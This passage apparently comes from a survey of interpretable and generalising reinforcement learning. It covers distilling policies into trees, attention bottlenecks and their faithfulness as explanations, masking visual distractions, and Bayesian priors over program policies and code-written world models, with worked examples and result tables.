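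A student with high fidelity to its teacher can still fail in the states that decide the outcome. The tree that checks for puddles agrees with its teacher 95% of the time but leads the agent off the cliff, while the tree that checks for the edge agrees only 85% of the time and keeps the agent from falling. Bastani and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the teacher walks left along a long corridor and then turns down a side passage to a reward, while a slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only once, at the side passage, but gets no reward, whereas one that always goes right disagrees at almost every step and gets nearly as much reward as the teacher. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice, where the rules with the lowest error did not always achieve the highest return.

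Two policies can agree perfectly and still work differently. Kohler and colleagues used a tree to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The tree chose the same amount as the expert's rule every time, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a measure of nitrogen. An agronomist confirmed that the inputs the tree relied on made sense. However, the expert's rule depends only on the number of days since planting, so in a season with different nitrogen readings the tree could apply fertiliser on different days. The 100% agreement could not have revealed this difference.

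A faithful copy also keeps the teacher's faults, as the Pong tree kept the shortcut. This is useful for understanding the network, but it means that copying a policy faithfully does not make it generalise better. When Kohler and colleagues corrected the tree, it became a better policy but no longer explained the network as well.

### Training the tree directly

Distillation can also fail when no small tree behaves much like the teacher. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the copied tree then performs poorly, even if a different tree of the same size would have done well. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses "information loss" to mean the difference between the trained policy and the policy people read. Its method, SYMPOL, avoids this loss by training the tree directly with PPO.

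The obstacle is that trees, like other programs, have no useful gradient. SYMPOL handles a test such as "speed > 0.3" as follows:

1. Subtract the threshold from the input. At a speed of 0.4, the result is 0.1.
2. Put the result through a smooth S-shaped function, which gives 0.52.
3. Round this to 1, meaning "yes", and follow that branch alone.
4. When adjusting the threshold, pretend that the rounding never happened and use the slope of the smooth function.

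A similar trick lets training change which input a test uses. Unlike the blend of programs in π-PRL, the policy is an ordinary tree throughout training, so it needs no conversion afterwards. A neural network estimates future reward during training but plays no part in choosing actions, so it doesn't need to be interpretable.

Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because changing the test at the top can send many states down a different branch. SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, reduces this instability by collecting more experience between updates as the policy improves. Its trees average about 50 nodes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods on control tasks, and clearly better than other ways of learning trees on several of them, including LunarLander.

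SYMPOL avoids information loss by design, since there is only one policy. The tree may still get less reward than a network would, though Marton and colleagues report that it did about as well in most of their environments. SYMPOL also can't explain an existing network.

### Copying into a fresh network

When the aim is better generalisation, the student can be a network with the same design as the teacher. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the teacher's weights can themselves harm generalisation, which is a reason to train the student instead of copying them. An agent's data change as it learns. At first it sees only states near the start, and its estimates of future reward are wrong. The network fits these early data, and traces of them may remain in its internal features after its behaviour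 has improved.

They first tested this idea on image classification, where they could control the data. They trained networks for 2,500 passes through a set of labelled pictures, and altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, they started with every label wrong and gradually corrected the labels. In another, they started with a small part of the data and gradually added the rest. The last 1,500 passes used all the pictures with correct labels. The networks ended up almost as accurate on the training pictures as a network trained on the full, correct data throughout, but significantly less accurate on new ones.

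If the teacher's choices on training data are good and only its internal features are damaged, a new network can learn the choices without the damage. Igl and colleagues' method, ITER (Iterated Relearning), repeats the following cycle:

1. Train a network with PPO for a while.
2. Create a new network with random weights.
3. Train it to match the old network's action probabilities and estimates of future reward on current data. Alongside this, train it on the reward itself, and gradually phase out the copying.
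4. Discard the old network and continue from step 1 with the new one.

The new network skips the early stage in which the agent blunders about near the start. A new agent trained from scratch with PPO would have to go through this stage too.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER on six Procgen games with five runs each. Averaged over the games, it achieved a higher return than PPO on test levels. In Climber, it improved the return on test levels but not on training levels, as their explanation predicts. In BigFish, both returns rose, so the student may simply have learned the game better. ITER also beat PPO in a task where the agent crosses a random series of rooms, and its advantage was larger when there were more rooms. ITER uses no additional experience, but it trains a second network on much of the same data, so the extra computation could account for part of the gain.

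*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends distillation from one student to several. Students that start from different random weights can agree on every training level and still make different mistakes on new ones, so combining their choices can cancel some of those mistakes. Mistakes they all share remain, such as those caused by a shortcut they all learned from the same teacher.

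Like LEEP, neither method makes a policy easier to read.

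## Attention as a limit on what the policy uses

A policy copied from one network into another still takes the whole screen as input, and people still cannot tell which parts it uses. Attention is a network component that weights or selects parts of the input before the policy computes an action. In principle, it could make policies easier to interpret, because people could see what an action depended on. It could also help policies generalise, because changes elsewhere on the screen would not affect the action. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists interpretability among the benefits of attention, but the weights are easy to misread.

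### Queries, keys and values

The standard formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a network divides a game screen into regions and computes two lists of numbers for each region, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the region gets, and the value is what the network passes on about the region. A query is a list as long as a key, and represents what the policy needs to know. Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

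To score a region, the network multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the region's key and adds up the results. It divides the score by √d, because longer queries and keys tend to produce larger sums. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the regions' values, each multiplied by its weight.

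For example, suppose each key has four numbers and the scores are 4 for a ghost, 2 for a dot and 0 for a piece of wall. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 2, 1 and 0, the output is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 1.58.

This is soft attention, which gives every region some weight, even the wall. Hard selection keeps only a few regions. It's a stricter limit but harder to train, because the selection, like a program, has no useful gradient.

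### Soft attention in Atari games

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, used soft attention as a bottleneck in Atari agents. Their agent chooses an action as follows:

1. An image-processing network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each with a key and a value. Both include numbers that encode the position, since the weighted sum would otherwise lose track of where things were.
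2. A second network, which has memory, issues four queries. These depend on its memory of earlier steps and not on the current frame.
3. Each query produces a set of weights over the grid and a weighted sum of the values.
4. The second network chooses an action from the four sums, the queries, its memory, and the previous action and reward.

The four sums contain 736 numbers, compared with 100,800 in the original frame, but this limit did not lower typical scores. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the agent's median over 57 games was 407%, compared with 285% for a similar agent without the bottleneck. Results varied a lot between games. In Kangaroo, the attention agent scored 0.6% and the other agent 179%.

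The attention weights can be drawn over the screen to show what the agent attends to. In Ms. Pac-Man, bright areas run along the paths the player could take next. In Space Invaders, bright areas that Mott and colleagues call "trip wires" sit on either side of the player's ship, and the agent moves away when a bullet crosses one.

In one of two checks on these attention maps, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the image in Seaquest at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only pixels, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This suggests that the agent responds to fish and doesn't just follow a memorised schedule, but an agent without attention might have done the same, and they don't report testing one.

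In the other check, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent play. Its score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The dark areas of the map therefore contribute little.

### A large weight with a small effect

The check does not show that the brightest area matters most. Suppose a ghost has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while a piece of fruit has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The ghost contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the sum and the fruit contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than five times as much. A map of the weights would still show the ghost as much brighter than the fruit. The cut-off would not expose the problem, because it would keep the fruit, whose weight of 0.1 is more than a tenth of 0.9.

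*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore recommends measuring the size of each value after it is multiplied by its attention weight. This is better than measuring the weight alone, but later layers may still discard a large contribution or amplify a small one.

A bright area of the attention map may also contain information from elsewhere in the image. Before Mott and colleagues' agent applies its attention weights, its image-processing network has already mixed each position with its neighbours. That network also has its own memory, through which information can spread further from frame to frame. The network that chooses the action can also rely on something it attended to ten frames earlier, which the current map doesn't show. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

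### Keeping ten patches out of 529

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used hard selection. Their agent reduces the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Its version of attention computes a query and a key for each patch, but no value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each patch gives to every other. Tang and colleagues describe this as each patch dividing one vote among all the patches. The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes and passes only their positions, 20 numbers in all, to a small network with memory that chooses the action.

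The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 for a PPO agent on the same task. Because the selection has no useful gradient, Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many random variations of the parameters and moves towards those that score best.

They tested it on two games. In CarRacing, the agent steers a car around a randomly generated track seen from above. It averaged 914 points, and an average above 900 counts as solving the game. In DoomTakeCover, it dodges fireballs in a room seen in the first person. It averaged 1,125, and the threshold is 750. They then changed details that should not matter and tested the same agent without further training. The table compares it with PPO on CarRacing and, on both games, with a "world model" agent, which learns to compress and predict what it sees.

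| Version | Ten-patch agent | PPO | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| Road and grass change colour slightly | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
| Red blob beside the road | 898 | 855 | 446 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | – | 959 |
| Higher walls | 934 | – | 243 |
| Different floor | 1,120 | – | 218 |
| Floating text | 1,035 | – | 240 |

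The ten-patch agent handled all six changes, though PPO also handled the red blob. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit their method and never altered the objects the agent attends to.

The agent failed under other changes. When a second, fake lane appeared beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on that instead. When YouTube videos replaced the grass, it attended to a cat in one of them. When random noise replaced the grass, it attended only to the noise, and its score fell to −58.

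### What the discarded patches still do

In Tang and colleagues' agent, the network that chooses the action never receives the 519 discarded patches, but those patches affect which ten the agent keeps. Suppose there are only three patches, showing a marker at a bend, the edge of the road and some grass, and the agent keeps one.

| | Votes for marker | Votes for edge | Votes for grass |
|---|---|---|---|
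| From the marker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From the edge | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| From the grass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The agent keeps the marker. Suppose the grass is repainted and its votes change to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, while the other two patches vote as before. The totals become 1.1, 1.6 and 0.3, and the agent keeps the edge instead. The grass has changed what the agent does without being selected. With 529 patches, many of them plain grass or road, such votes could easily decide which patches the agent keeps. This may partly explain why background noise was so damaging.

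The selected patches can also mislead about what information the agent uses. Tang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with the noisy background. These agents also attended only to the noise and never to the road, yet they averaged 577 with 10 patches and 660 with 20. They had apparently learned to steer away from the noise, using its position to tell where the road was.

A limit set by hand does not have this leak. The networks that received only Karel's perceptions had no access to the rest of the grid, so they could not respond to it.

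### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have debated attention maps in more detail for networks that process text than for policies. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that answer questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and quite different weights should change the prediction.

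They found that neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and how sensitive the prediction was to that word averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. For one negative review, the original weights picked out the word "waste", but the network predicted a negative review with the same confidence under an alternative set that picked out "was".

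The results depended on how the network processed the text before the attention step. Jain and Wallace's main networks read the text in both directions before weighting it, so each position could contain information about the whole text. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were not a fair comparison. The part of the network that produces the weights was trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace removed it and searched for new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that a single network could produce all those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not refute it.

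They proposed four tests:

- Fix all the weights to be equal and retrain. On three of six datasets the network did almost as well, so its attention could not explain much there.
- Train the same network several times from different random starts, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one medical dataset they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights for it less striking.
- Give the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal ones, so the original weights contained useful information about which words matter.
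- Train a complete second network to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked, although the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. When the simpler network used weights from such a network, its score on film reviews dropped to 0.700.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They concede that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Five years later, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

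People usually look at a policy's attention map to find out whether the agent will fail when something changes. A map must be faithful, not just plausible, to show this. Mott and colleagues' agent mixes information across the screen before it applies its attention weights, so it resembles the networks for which Jain and Wallace found weak correlations. Tang and colleagues' patches are raw pixels, so each one contains only what a viewer sees in it.

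Jain and Wallace suggest that hard selection may be more transparent, because only the selected inputs can affect the output. This is true of the small network that chooses the action in Tang and colleagues' agent, but not of the whole policy, because image patches that aren't selected still vote on which ones are.

Recent evidence from robots also suggests caution in interpreting attention maps. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that alters the internal activations of a robot policy as it runs. The attention maps looked much the same with and without the alteration, and the share of attention on the object the robot was handling hardly changed, so comparing the maps would not have revealed the alteration.

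### Masking distractions

An attention map can help a policy generalise even if it explains the policy's decisions poorly. Several methods train policies to ignore parts of the image, mainly so that the policies still work when the background changes.

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, turned saliency maps from a way of inspecting a policy into part of its training. Their method, SGQN, computes how sensitive the estimated action value is to each pixel, keeps the most sensitive pixels and blanks out the others. It then adds two objectives to the usual training:

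- The action value should be the same for the full image and the masked one. If the network estimates 10 for the full image and 7 for the masked one, the penalty is (10 − 7)² = 9.
- From an altered copy of the image, for example with different colours, the network should be able to predict which pixels were important in the original.

The two objectives are meant to help each other, since sharper maps give the network better targets to predict. Bertoin and colleagues report that SGQN generalised better than earlier methods on the DMControl generalisation benchmark, in which simulated robots perform familiar tasks with new colours and backgrounds.

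They note that the method relies on the first saliency maps being reasonably good. If a Pong agent has started to use the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, the paddle's pixels will be among those its policy is most sensitive to, and the penalty will encourage the agent to depend on them even more.

*MaDi* (2023) learns to produce the masks. It scored best or close to best on many tasks from two benchmarks with visual distractions, and was also tested on a real robot arm. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) restricts attention to a single blurred oval described by five numbers, and trains it by comparing how different gazes affect the agent's return. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) separates the network's features into those that matter for the task and those that don't. An image rebuilt from the relevant features shows the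 robot's posture without the distracting background.

Keeping some of the background may work better than removing it all. *SegDAC* (2025) uses existing vision models to cut the image into labelled segments, such as "robot", "gripper" and "small box", and gives these to the policy. Policies trained with background segments coped better with visual changes than policies trained without them. This is probably because the vision models let some irrelevant segments through by mistake, so a policy benefits from practice at ignoring them.

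### New backgrounds and new rules

All of these methods depend on an assumption that *DeGuV* (2025), which uses depth measurements to mask distractions for robot arms, states openly: the distractions do not affect the optimal action values, Q\*. If m(s) is the image s with the distractions removed, then

Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(m(s), a)

for every action a. A policy that uses only m(s) can then play optimally, and replacing the wallpaper cannot change its actions as long as the mask still removes it. But if the floor becomes slippery or the enemies move differently, Q\* itself changes. The same picture now calls for a different action, and no choice of pixels to hide can supply it.

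Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested agents on Atari games with changed colours and with changed object behaviour. Their method, OCCAM, detects the objects on the screen and blacks out everything else before the image reaches a PPO agent. Some versions also replace each object with a rectangle, either plain or marked to show the object's type. Masked agents did as well as or better than ordinary ones in the original games, and kept much more of their performance when colours changed. Their scores could still fall sharply when objects, such as the cars in Freeway, behaved differently.

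Pong is an exception. When the opponent was changed to stop moving as the ball approached the agent, which left the agent's own task intact, the ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −4. The agent that saw the objects on a black background still scored 20, while an agent that received a list of object properties fell to −21, the worst possible score. Masking therefore seems to have prevented the shortcut, even though the opponent's paddle remained visible and still moved with the ball during training. Blüml and colleagues credit the masks together with the convolutional network's bias toward nearby features, since the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle. But the ordinary agent also had a convolutional network, so it isn't clear why the masks made the difference.

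Masking can even make a policy less robust. In River Raid, the player flies along a river, and OCCAM's masks remove the river because it isn't an object. In the original game, masked and ordinary agents both scored about 8,000 points. In a version with a straight river, the ordinary agent lost 15% of its score and the masked agents lost between 63% and 67%. The masked agents had probably learned where to fly from the original layout, and when it changed, they could not see the banks to adjust.

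## Bayesian priors over programs and world models

Like the masks that hid the river in River Raid, every method of generalising rests on an assumption about what new levels share with old ones. Bayesian methods write theirs down as a prior over hypotheses, and Bayes' rule then updates it:

posterior probability of a hypothesis ∝ its prior probability × the probability of the data if it is true

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. The agent can then choose an action by a weighted vote, where each hypothesis's weight is its posterior probability.

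The hypotheses can be policies, such as "go to the cheese", or models of how the world works, such as "touching the cheese ends the level". A policy gives an action directly, while a model only predicts what actions would lead to, so the agent also needs a planner to try out actions in the model and pick a good sequence. But the model stays useful when the goal changes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice, and says this would be hard to explain without a model.

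Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP also relies on a prior over versions of the task, but their LEEP algorithm leaves that prior implicit. The methods below build their hypotheses from programs, making it easier to specify which hypotheses are more probable.

### Two programs that fit equally well

Suppose a grammar builds programs through a series of choices, each between two equally likely options. A program that takes 10 choices has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰ and one that takes 12 has 2⁻¹², so shorter programs are more probable.

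Consider two programs for Pong. The first moves the paddle towards the opponent's height and takes 10 choices. The second moves it towards the ball's height and takes 12, because the ball flickers and the program has to remember where it last was. In ordinary games the opponent follows the ball, so suppose both programs fit an expert's demonstrations equally well. The data then cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the posterior depends only on the prior:

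probability of the opponent program = 2⁻¹⁰ / (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹²) = 0.8

The ball program gets the remaining 0.2, so the shortcut wins the vote. More demonstrations will not change this if both programs fit them equally well. A preference for short programs therefore does not protect against shortcuts, which are often short.

A demonstration in which the opponent stands still would distinguish the two programs. Suppose the ball is above the agent's paddle, the opponent is below it, and the expert moves up. To allow for mistakes, assume the expert has a 0.95 probability of making the move the correct program predicts and a 0.05 probability of making the opposite move. Multiplying each program's current probability by the probability of the observed move under that program gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the opponent program and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for the ball program, which rescale to 0.17 and 0.83. A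 second, independent demonstration of this kind raises the ball program's probability to 0.99.

Keeping both programs lets a computer search for states in which the probable programs disagree and ask the expert about those states, even if nobody has yet suspected that the opponent's paddle matters. This works only if the ball program is among the hypotheses. If the language cannot refer to the ball, that program has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

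### Policies from a few demonstrations

In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020) put a prior of this kind over policies. They tested it on six games, each played by clicking cells in a grid whose size varies between levels. In Nim, for example, two players take matchsticks from two piles, and whoever takes the last one wins. In Fence In, the player builds fences around a sheep.

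Silver and colleagues propose logical program policies, which have two layers. The bottom layer consists of small programs that each check a yes-or-no condition about a possible click, such as whether the cell to the right contains a matchstick. The top layer combines the results with "and", "or" and "not" to determine which clicks are allowed, and the policy picks one of those at random.

The grammar gives each small program a probability. In a game with four possible cell contents, the program "the clicked cell contains a matchstick" requires three choices with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.25, so its prior is 1/32. Checking the cell one to the right instead also requires choosing a horizontal shift (0.25), a direction (0.5) and a distance of one (0.99), which lowers the prior to about 1/259. A distance of two has a probability of only 0.0099, which makes the program another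 100 times less probable. This builds in a strong assumption that neighbouring cells matter most. The prior of a whole policy is proportional to the product of its programs' priors.

Computing the exact posterior would mean scoring every possible policy, so Silver and colleagues approximate it:

1. List the small programs, starting with the most probable.
2. Run them on the demonstrations. Treat the expert's clicks as correct and all other possible clicks in the same states as wrong. A few of those would in fact have been fine.
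3. Use an ordinary decision-tree algorithm to find a combination of programs that separates the correct clicks from the wrong ones, and read the tree as a logical formula.
4. Score the resulting policy by its prior times the probability it gives the demonstrations. Keep the 25 best policies found so far.
5. Add more programs to the list and repeat.

At test time the 25 policies vote, with weights proportional to their scores. This is Bayesian, although the posterior covers only 25 policies.

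Searching over small programs takes far less computation than searching over whole policies. A winning policy for Nim can combine six small programs, and Silver and colleagues estimate that a direct search would have to go through more than 13 billion policies to reach it. Six hours of direct search did not find a winning policy. Their method needed fewer than 100 small programs and about a second on a laptop.

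In all six games, policies learned from five or fewer demonstrations could win every test level. Performance depended on which demonstrations were chosen, and the researchers report both the average and the best result over ten sets.

They are also claimed to need 20 to 1,000 times less data than neural networks. This range comes from only two games, Nim and a chess puzzle called Checkmate Tactic, and two kinds of convolutional network trained to copy the expert from the raw grid. A network that applies the same weights everywhere on the grid needed 100 demonstrations for Nim and 500 for the puzzle, while a more standard design needed 1,000 and 5,000. Dividing 100 and 5,000 by the five demonstrations that the program policies needed gives the range of 20 to 1,000. The claim therefore does not cover the other four games, agents that learn from reward, or networks that receive the same small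 programs as inputs.

Silver and colleagues did test networks with those inputs, along with versions of their method that had weaker priors. The table shows how many of nine test levels each one won.

| Version | Nim | Checkmate Tactic | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star | Fence In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Prior that only counts programs | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
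| Uniform prior | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Neural network with the same programs as inputs | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The method still won every level in four games with a uniform prior, which treats all programs as equally probable. The language and the logical form therefore seem to account for most of the success, with the grammar's probabilities contributing less. The network did badly in most of the games even with the right features, whereas the small Karel network generalised once it had the programs' perceptions.

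The prior can also be too strong. In tests on imperfect demonstrations of Nim, Silver and colleagues let the method treat some clicks as mistakes. When they set the assumed error rate too high, the method selected an overly simple policy and treated the clicks that didn't fit it as errors. A very small assumed rate worked well, even when a fifth of the expert's actions were random.

In a preliminary test on Breakout, a policy learned from one 500-frame demonstration matched the expert's score over the same length of play from ten new starting positions. To make the search manageable, the researchers restricted the programs to four of the screen's 15 pixel values, those of the ball and paddle. This restriction, which they call a "problem-specific hack", specifies which objects matter and so rules out many shortcuts in advance.

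The most probable policies contain between 9 and 97 small programs. A reader can understand a single clause, such as "click an empty cell that has a block below it and the parachutist above it", but 97 programs are a lot to read. The agent also acts on the votes of 25 policies, so reading only the most probable one doesn't always show what the agent will do.

### Learning the rules of a game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, put Bayesian inference over models instead of policies. They call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning, because it starts from assumptions like those people have about objects, causes and goals. Their agent, EMPA, describes each game in a small language with three kinds of rule:

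- How each type of object moves, such as "red blocks chase the player".
- What happens when two types touch, such as "the player picks up the key".
- What ends the game, such as "the player wins when no diamonds are left".

With ten types of object, this language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA's prior gives them all the same probability, so it does not favour short descriptions. Its assumptions come from the limits of the language, in which objects affect each other only by touching and two objects of the same type always behave alike. One collision is therefore usually enough to learn a rule, and EMPA plans actions that cause each kind of collision it has not yet seen.

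The language could also exclude some unintended goals. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the usual levels equally well. EMPA's hypotheses include only endings in which the number of objects of some type falls to zero, so it could learn "no coins are left" but not "the player is far enough to the right". The same restriction would exclude the intended goal if someone wanted the agent to reach a place with no object in it.

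EMPA is only partly Bayesian. It keeps probabilities for the ways each type of object might move. For collisions it keeps only the most probable rule, and for winning it keeps a list of possible conditions and tries to satisfy them all. It then plans as if the most probable model were true.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, made up of 27 originals and their variants. Each game had four to six levels and 20 human players. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so that people could not recognise a key or a door. The measure of learning efficiency was

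(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005, while one who wins two levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008.

EMPA learned more efficiently than people in about two-thirds of the 90 games, and was within a factor of ten of their efficiency in 79. A deep Q-network variant, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games. DDQN also had trouble with new layouts. In Butterflies, it won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, but did not win the fifth, where the obstacles were slightly different, in the rest of its million steps. EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 steps.

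This comparison does not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. DDQN received images, while EMPA received a list of objects, with the one it controlled and the walls already identified. More importantly, the games were written in the language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the correct model was always among them. Tsividis and colleagues did not intend DDQN as a fair competitor, and they leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit the language less well. EMPA also failed at many games when they removed its planned exploration or its planning heuristics, so Bayesian inference alone was not enough.

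### Models written by language models

Recent systems write their world models in a general-purpose programming language such as Python and use a language model to propose the programs, as FunSearch did for policies.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write a world model in Python from an agent's experience. The program predicts the next state and the reward. It must reproduce every transition and reward seen so far, and it must be optimistic, meaning that it predicts a reward for some sequence of actions. For example, if the agent has to open a door and has never found the key, the program might predict a reward for touching the key. Even if this prediction is false, it leads the agent to the key.

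WorldCoder does not assign probabilities to world models, so it is not Bayesian about how the world works. GPT-4 is more likely to write some programs than others, which acts as an informal prior, but nobody can state that prior or check it. The system uses Bayes' rule only to decide which faulty draft to repair next. It estimates the chance that repairing each draft will succeed and lowers that estimate after each failure, so repeated failures on one draft make it worth trying another. For example, a draft that explains 60% of the data starts with an estimated chance of 4/7, or 57%. After one failed repair this falls to 50%, which is where a draft that explains half the data starts.

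In Sokoban, WorldCoder built its model from the first 50 actions, and the model remained correct on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Tang, Key and Ellis acknowledge that GPT-4 had almost certainly read descriptions of Sokoban. But that knowledge alone was not enough to play well, since a language model choosing each action directly solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also requires a fully visible world with discrete symbols and no randomness.

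Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, relaxed some of these limits by replacing the single program with hundreds of small ones, each describing one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". The model multiplies their predictions together:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first program assigns to a next state, and the weight θ₁ determines how much that program counts. Suppose one program, with a weight of 1, assigns probability 0.9 to the player climbing and 0.1 to staying put. Another, with a weight of 0.5, assigns 0.2 and 0.8. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying gives 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 and 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.09, which rescale to 0.82 and 0.18. A program that has no bearing on an event assigns all outcomes the same probability, so it doesn't change the result.

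PoE-World fits its programs' weights to make the observed data as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights, and deletes programs whose weights end up near zero. The penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior that favours small weights. But the method keeps only one set of weights rather than a posterior distribution over them, so its predictions reflect randomness in the game but not uncertainty about the rules.

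They tested it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of further play. The Pong variant has three balls and three opponents, and the Montezuma's Revenge variant has a new layout.

| Agent | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
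| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much faster than PPO and did only slightly worse in the Pong variant than in the original, but it still lost badly at both. In Montezuma's Revenge it was the only agent to reach the key, which is worth 100 points. That score overstates its reliability, since the planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts in the original game and four of nine in the variant. The agents could play the variants before the test, so these results don't show how well the model works in a new game without practice.

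The newest systems still write world models as programs, but most do not use Bayesian inference. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) reports a mean success rate 23.5 points above the best earlier code-based model. *Mind-Studio* (2026) builds models for Atari games in which the agent cannot see everything, and reports a next-state prediction score of 48.7%, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had measured 31% for PoE-World on random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, so the games or measures probably differ. *OPINE-World* (2026) applies programmatic models to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments.

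*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) computes a posterior over programs written by a language model, though outside reinforcement learning. The language model proposes several simulators for some scientific data, and the method computes the probability of each simulator and of its numerical settings. But the method assigns probability only to the proposed simulators, so the posterior can be confident and wrong if the correct simulator is not among them.

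### What the methods cost

All of these systems need symbolic input, which somebody has to provide. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used an existing tool that lists the objects in Atari games, but had to correct it by hand for each game. They say these corrections made it infeasible to test the full Atari collection. An error in the list can cause errors in every program that uses it.

Finding the programs is also slow and expensive. Each run of PoE-World took about eight hours and used about $20 of language model calls, not counting planning, which sometimes used 100 processors at once. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that repeatedly writing, repairing and running such models takes substantial resources.

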